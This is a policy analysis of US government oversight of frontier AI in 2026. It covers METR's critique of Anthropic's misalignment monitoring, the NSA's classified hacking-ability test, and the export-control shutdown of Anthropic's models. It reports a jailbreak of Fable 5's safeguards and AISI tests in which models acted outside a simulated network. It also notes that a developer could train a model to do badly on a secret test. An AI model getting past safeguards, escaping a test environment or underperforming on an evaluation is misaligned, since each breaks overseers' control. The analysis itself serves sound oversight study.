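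In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's later claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

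Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. METR could correct this impression because it had access to private evidence, but outsiders still cannot examine the examples themselves.

In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In September, Anthropic had said it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

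Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so METR's estimate may not have been the reason.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in November, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may be a sensible precaution, but it lets the company decide what the public sees about its own risks. Outsiders have to trust METR about this evidence, much as they have to trust the NNSA on nuclear testing. But they know where METR disagreed with Anthropic and that METR considered the redacted evidence important.

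METR needed Anthropic's consent, and a developer with more to hide could refuse. For misalignment, then, the resource evaluators most clearly lack is a legal right to company data. A security agency could hold that right, but so could a civilian regulator, as the EPA did with CFC producers.

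## The NSA's role in testing AI models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a formal role in testing frontier models but no legal right to obtain them. The agency spies on foreign communications and networks, and it protects the computer systems that the US government uses for military and intelligence work. A model that finds software flaws is useful for both jobs, so the NSA has its own reasons to want such a model while also judging how dangerous it is.

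### How the order works

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the treasury secretary, the NSA director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to jointly create a secret test of AI hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for sharing models. They had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department, through NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST.

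Suppose a company has nearly finished a new model and wants to give it to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October. Under the order, it would go through four steps:

1. The company asks the government whether the model is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking ability reaches the secret threshold.
2. Officials run the classified test. The NSA director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Department of War.
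3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release, so from about 1 September.
4. The company and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next. The partners can use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before the public, including criminals, can use it.

The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else. It also does not give the government any new power if its testers find something alarming.

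The order's wording leaves some doubt about who sets the threshold. Officials from several agencies are to "determine the threshold", but the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes this to mean that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, thinks the director does both. Liu's reading fits the grammar better, but IAPS's makes better sense of the order as a whole, since somebody has to designate the models. Under either reading, the Commerce Department has a say in designing the test, but the director is not required to consult it about the decision.

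### What is voluntary

Companies can refuse to hand over their models, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing one. But the NSA can assess any model it is able to use, even if the developer objects, and it need not tell the developer the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest".

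The label has no legal consequences for a company under the order, but it could still matter to a cautious customer or to a later Congress looking for an existing list of dangerous models.

The NSA's role became more definite as the order was drafted. In May, people familiar with the plan told reporters that the agency would "potentially" run classified tests of models that companies offered before public release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Sharing was already voluntary under that plan. The signed order has the NSA director decide which models it covers, whether or not a company offers them. It also moved the government's 30-day period from just before the public launch to before the release to trusted partners.

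Supporters of putting security agencies in charge of AI safety expect this to bring money and coercive authority, but the order supplied neither. Agencies must carry it out with whatever funds they already have, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. When the EPA let its ozone work lapse in the 1980s, an environmental group sued and won deadlines, but nobody could use this order to make the NSA resume testing models if it stopped.

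### The halt on CAISI's publications

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI, which was already short of money and had no statute to protect it. Officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its test results for frontier models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and the companies that work with them. He noted that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He wanted CAISI to work with the NSA, whose expertise he called "world-class", and to publish "to the extent possible".

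The halt either did not cover everything or did not last. The centre's publications page at NIST includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. Another post covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. The centre has also published joint work with the UK's AISI, advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. The public can comment on the draft until February 2027.

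So the centre continued, or soon resumed, publishing its methods and its assessments of Chinese models, but outsiders have had trouble getting its findings on the newest American ones. One innocent explanation is that Z.ai publishes its models' weights, so anyone can download and test them, and CAISI has no confidentiality agreement to respect. But the pattern also suits a government competing with China. A report that a Chinese model is easy to hijack helps American companies sell theirs, while a report of the same fault in an American model would not, though a hospital choosing software needs both.

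### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government was influencing releases before its new framework existed. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a limited group. The public release followed in July, and in August federal agencies could get the models through OpenAI's approved government service, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The order describes roughly the same sequence, with a small group first and the public later, but the framework was not due until 1 August and no law required OpenAI to agree.

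A company still has reasons to agree. It may want federal contracts, and it may want to avoid harsher methods, such as the compulsory order that the administration issued against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The arrangement may also go well beyond GPT-5.6. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and likened the result to "a secret regulatory regime".

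If VandeHei is right, the NSA has more influence than the order suggests, and some of that influence has probably reduced risk by delaying models that were not ready. But he did not name the models or describe what was wrong with them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency stopped a dangerous release, protected a secret or made a mistake.

A White House official confirmed at the beginning of August that the framework had been finished on time. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as voluntary assessments of whether a model could carry out cyber-attacks. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The same week, lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc"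 (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then, groups from the left and the right had joined in asking for its release. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) objected on commercial grounds that the big developers had seen the rules in advance, while most open-source developers had not. A large company could therefore prepare its next model for the review, while a start-up would have to guess at the rules.

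Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they were almost entirely blacked out, with the names of two officials among the few legible details. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secret criteria known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had reached with the group that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

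### An outside check on the NSA

Liu objects that one agency both writes the standard and applies it, a concern as much about error as about abuse. If the classified test relied on a type of software that few companies still use, a model could fail it and still be very good at breaking into modern systems. The people best placed to notice this flaw would be those who wrote the test.

Liu proposes that the Department of War appoint some of its federally funded research centres to check the evaluation standards. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.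 She accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the laboratories already work for the department.

This would catch technical mistakes without spreading secrets much further, but it would do less about conflicts of interest. The laboratories would be independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but would rely on the defence budget, and the NSA sponsors one of Liu's candidates, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor may find it easier to tell its sponsor that a test question is badly designed than to say that the sponsor wants access to a model for the wrong reasons.

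She also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. At present, a regional electricity company cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access or what it would have to change to qualify. Publishing them would reveal very little, since the criteria concern the partner's work and security, not the weaknesses of any model.

The case for keeping the test itself secret is stronger. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the label. Some tasks may use unrepaired flaws, which attackers could exploit if the tasks were published. A rival might also learn from the threshold which kinds of attack the NSA considers difficult.

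But parts of a test can be public. Scale AI keeps the questions in its chemistry benchmark private, yet it has published what the benchmark covers and how well models do on it. The NSA could likewise describe the abilities it measures and report how many models it has tested and how many it has designated. Outsiders would still have to trust its judgement of a particular model, but they could see whether the programme was active.

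### What a test of hacking ability leaves out

A model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon but fall below the NSA's threshold because it isn't exceptionally good at hacking. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at many things, so a cyber threshold will probably cover most of them, but the scheme it triggers is built around cyber-security. Biological and chemical tests still depend on CAISI's separate agreements with developers and on the taskforce CAISI leads, and nuclear tests depend on the NNSA.

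The threshold also measures a model's capabilities rather than its tendencies. In AISI's July tests, both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were able to act outside the simulated network, but Mythos 5 did so in a much larger share of its runs. That difference may be misleading, but even a real difference would not show up in a benchmark of hacking ability. Detecting it requires observing how a model behaves when it is stuck, or when there is no sign that it is being monitored. The NSA could do this work, though there is no special reason to choose it over other testers.

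The White House excluded open-weight models, whose learned weights anyone can download and alter, from the voluntary programme. Officials told developers about the exclusion in August, on the day that Cairncross said at a conference that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

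Early testing arguably matters most for open-weight models. If the government finds a problem in a closed model after its release, the company can add a filter or switch the model off. But once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot get it back, and users can remove its safeguards. The NSA may still run its benchmark on an open-weight model after release, but by then the result can only help defenders prepare. These models may have been excluded for a practical reason, such as small developers' inability to meet security requirements. The exclusion also fits a policy of spreading American models abroad, and the White House has not published enough to show which reason prevailed.

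The scheme also has a gap for models that companies never release. The 30 days count back from a planned release to trusted partners, and a model that stays inside the company has no such release. The company can volunteer it for testing at any time, but nothing in the scheme prompts it to.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. He did not say which companies had agreed. Defense One noted that "access" could mean several things. The agency might use a model through a service that the company controls, run a copy on government computers or use it to test the security of classified networks. None of these necessarily involves checking whether the model itself is safe.

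Under a separate national-security directive from June, intelligence and defence agencies are to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. The NSA is thus supposed to adopt new models quickly while also examining them cautiously under another document.

The NSA was an early user of Anthropic's Mythos and already had Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA, whose job is purely defensive, did not yet have it, which was odd if the aim was to protect hospitals and power grids.

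By August the NSA was experimenting with Mythos, according to officials whom the New York Times interviewed and Defense One cited. The agency used the model to test the defences of US military networks, and evaluated how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The NSA's work of protecting American systems can conflict with its work of spying on foreign ones, because countries use the same products. For example, while testing a model, the NSA might find a flaw in a router used by both American hospitals and a foreign ministry. If it tells the manufacturer, an update will protect the hospitals but also close a way into the ministry. If it keeps quiet, it can spy on the ministry, but the hospitals stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

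The NSA once kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool that exploited it. The tool leaked, and in 2017 attackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The agency had warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

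The executive order leans towards repairing software flaws. It set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to find and confirm flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. The NSA also has a centre for AI security, which describes its approach as bringing "a hacker mindset to defense". This makes the agency useful, because people who break into networks for a living know what attackers look for. But the order does not oblige the NSA to pass on every flaw it finds using a company's model. A developer could insist that it does, because the order allows for restrictions on how the government uses a model it receives, but it is unknown whether any developer has done so.

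### The request to pause cryptography research

The agency's two interests overlap most in cryptography. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and much of it depends on mathematical problems that no known computer can solve in a reasonable time. The NSA wants to keep American encryption secure while being able to break foreign encryption, but much of the world uses the same methods. A large enough quantum computer would break some of these methods, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

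VandeHei reported that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December, sooner than the companies had anticipated, the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum encryption for national-security systems.

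The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that any further work was to go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had asked for a pause, and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work and use it to break encryption.

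Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award in computer science for her work on the foundations of cryptography, replied on 4 December in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supported closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but opposed slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she did not think that mathematical discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, although her argument is standard in her field.

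Her argument is strongest if rivals are close behind. If Chinese researchers would find the same weakness within months, an American pause would mostly delay defenders. If they are years away, and their fastest route is to steal American research, doing less of that research and guarding it better would give defenders more time to replace the vulnerable systems. Outsiders don't know which is true, partly because the companies have kept their methods and the dates of their discoveries secret.

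OpenAI and Anthropic answered on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years early.

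The companies did not announce a pause. Citing Goldwasser, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that American laboratories were not the only ones doing it. This suggests that the NSA's power was limited. The agency could make requests, and the companies consulted it closely about what to disclose and when, but they felt free to defend the research in public.

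*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or revealed whether the flaws break or only weaken them. Without those details, rumours spread, including fears that banks were days from being exposed. Naming the standards would let banks replace the affected methods first, but it would also show attackers where to look, so the silence is defensible for a while.

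The NSA's public warning is good evidence that it takes its defensive job seriously, because a secret weakness in old encryption methods becomes much less useful for spying if everyone adopts stronger ones. The weakness would still have some use, since intelligence services can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have the means. This is one of the dangers the NSA warned about, but the NSA could do the same with foreign messages. Confining research to a team that works closely with the agency would keep the details from China and also give the NSA an early view of any new way to read those messages.

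On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that its collaboration would let American companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence" (Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

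In this case, a security agency apparently tried to slow research that it considered dangerous, though critics expect such agencies to favour speed. But it reportedly feared helping China, so caution and competition were both reasons to slow the research. A harder case would be a weakness that the NSA could exploit and its rivals were unlikely to find.

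## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that night. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order that made government testing of models voluntary. The letter is the clearest case of national-security law giving the US government coercive authority over a frontier developer, but a civilian department held that authority.

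### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it had explicit approval.

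Some officials were already uneasy about who was using Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

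After the launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Fable, a way past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with the White House about something else. Officials referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

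Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national-security threat that it did not describe. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

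### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by that Sunday, but two days later the talks had stalled. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

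Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Spencer Fane, a law firm that had sued the government on behalf of an Anthropic customer, lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments.

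### The legal route

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can require a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of export by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, often before it issued public rules. The chip designer Nvidia received one as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

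Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions that Lutnick's letter cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the department's regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

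Treating online access to a model as an export was new. The model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a user in Toronto receives answers but not the model. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

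The regulations also count the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the model. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the same rules exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

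In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) suggests another argument, that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information people need to build or use hacking tools. The argument would apply better to a request for attack software than to a request to translate a poem, but the order covered both.

Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". In favour of the order, the export lawyer Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. She sees a frontier model as the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

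On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that was building Fable into software for managing legal cases, sued to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). Its developers in Canada had lost access. Legion argued that no existing export classification covers models that customers use over the internet, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes, so the suit did not produce a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

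Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also find negotiating faster. But if every developer settles, Commerce can keep using a power that no judge has examined. EPA's authority over CFCs had a firmer legal basis, because Congress had explicitly granted it and the limits applied to every producer.

### The government's reasons

Officials believed the jailbreak was dangerous. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. A senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to damage the company with a false alarm.

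The government also answered the complaint that it had singled out one developer. An official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. Any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could strengthen its defences. On this view, a weakness in safeguards that would be tolerable in an ordinary model is more serious in one with so much hacking ability.

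Officials also distrusted Anthropic's response. Sacks wrote that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it, putting the consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official complaining of the company's "recklessness" and reports that the government had told Anthropic its launch would be the first test of the new executive order. Another official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with ...", a remark repeated by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

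Concern about Chinese access may also have prompted the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

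### Anthropic's account

Anthropic gives a very different account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It says Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

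The company also argues that the jailbreak never unlocked the abilities it most wanted to protect. Fable's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A user who bypasses part of this margin may get help with routine defensive work while the dangerous requests stay blocked. Anthropic says Amazon's finding was of this kind and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

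A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had not refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so a programmer who wants help with an ordinary bug may get an answer from that model instead.

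Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement is more reassuring than the company's word alone, although the public heard about it from Anthropic. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its verdict also somewhat supports the company's view that the original danger was small.

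Some outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cyber-security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

### How much risk fell

The order probably led to a better safeguard. Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak before it told the government, so Anthropic might have fixed it anyway. But Anthropic considered the behaviour low-risk, and fixing it annoyed paying customers. Without government pressure, Anthropic would have had less reason to act so quickly.

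The improvement was probably small, at least against the reported technique. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, an attacker stopped by the new classifier can get the same help from GPT-5.5 or from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. But the comparisons cover only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a patient attacker might have built on their method to get something that no weaker model could provide. The government may have had evidence of this, but it has not published any.

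Anthropic's wider promises could matter more than the classifier. The company offered the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for testing and to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing with the government. The rest will reduce risk only if testers find problems and somebody fixes them.

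The company also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of the four criteria. A trick would score high on all four if it gave beginners new ways to attack many kinds of system, worked on the first try and was already on a public forum. On 12 June, Anthropic and the government were arguing about whether the jailbreak was serious without a shared definition of the word. An agreed scale would at least let a company and a government argue about the same facts.

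But the order also left Mythos 5's users, selected partners who were looking for flaws in their own systems, without the model for at least two weeks. Amazon's report was about Fable's safeguards, which Mythos 5 largely lacked by design, so it was a reason to withdraw Fable but a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from companies that defend power grids or banks. The suspicion about Chinese access is a better reason, if it was well founded.

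### A rule about nationality

A jailbreak works equally well for an American and a foreigner, but the order would have let a fraudster in Ohio keep using Fable while forbidding it to a nurse in Toronto. It also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Mythos 5 until 26 June and from Fable until 30 June, although some of them might have been the best people to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein warned that even a narrower control, on the weights alone, could shut out foreign employees.

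The order protected people from American criminals only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones and had to shut everyone out. During the dispute, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports. If the company can tell them apart in future, a similar order could leave a dangerous model available to any American who wanted to misuse it.

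Nationality matters more if the main danger is espionage. A foreign intelligence service has more skill and patience than most criminals, and the United States cannot easily prosecute its officers. But Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, and spies can pay an American to open an account. The regulation Lutnick cited is about military-intelligence users in particular countries, while his letter restricted nearly every foreigner, including those in allied countries.

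Officials had first asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone. They seem to have used a rule about foreigners because export law was the fastest way they had to compel the company. A law written for dangerous models could have let them suspend the faulty product for everyone while vetted users kept Mythos 5.

### The effect on allies

The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the order ended the offer days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cyber-security agency did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

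Some of the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview, an older model, kept that access after the order, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* noted that the order did not mention this version, although the model had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

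It is less clear whether AISI, which had tested both new models before launch, kept its access during the 18 days of controls. The order's definition of foreign nationals included foreign organisations, and Chatham House lists non-American safety institutes among those the restrictions affected. But eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* states that AISI could still test Mythos 5 after the US government restricted the model to selected American organisations. The two accounts may refer to different weeks. AISI was using Mythos 5 in its cyber tests in late July.

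AISI later lost early access to a new model without any export order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first submitting it to AISI, although similar American bodies had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. That month the White House reportedly asked American laboratories to hold back new models from AISI, and developers knew from the June order what could follow if they refused a request.

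British politicians concluded that Britain could not rely on American models. A House of Commons committee warned in July that the country might lose key technologies at its partners' "whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). That week researchers told Parliament that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). They proposed that Britain develop advanced AI jointly with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea.

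Other countries may turn to models that no government can switch off. RUSI expects restrictions on American models to increase the appeal of open-weight models, including Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen. That could make everyone less safe, because users can remove open-weight models' safeguards. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, but any country could avoid the restrictions by joining. Neither the June letter nor the one that withdrew it included such terms for allies.

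### An improvised decision

Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, who had evaluated it and whether other models could do the same things. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the statute requires for emerging technologies.

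Spencer Fane points out that the withdrawal letter set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's commitments bind only Anthropic, so other developers still had to guess what would get a model pulled. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", in which companies would not risk defying the White House.

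Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, blamed "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the bureau that stopped Fable also allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports a similar complaint from Dean Ball, a former Trump official. If the aim was to keep dangerous abilities from China, selling it the chips that run powerful models undermines that, and the government's share of the proceeds suggests that revenue sometimes took priority. Others suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for its separate conflict with the military, which Sacks denied.

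A Commerce spokesman defended the department's speed, telling Semafor that it had needed only two weeks to protect security while keeping America's lead in AI. The government initially moved even faster, and Anthropic's models were offline about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. British ministers could not have acted this way, and EPA took years to regulate CFCs. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, a slow public process might have left it open to attackers for months.

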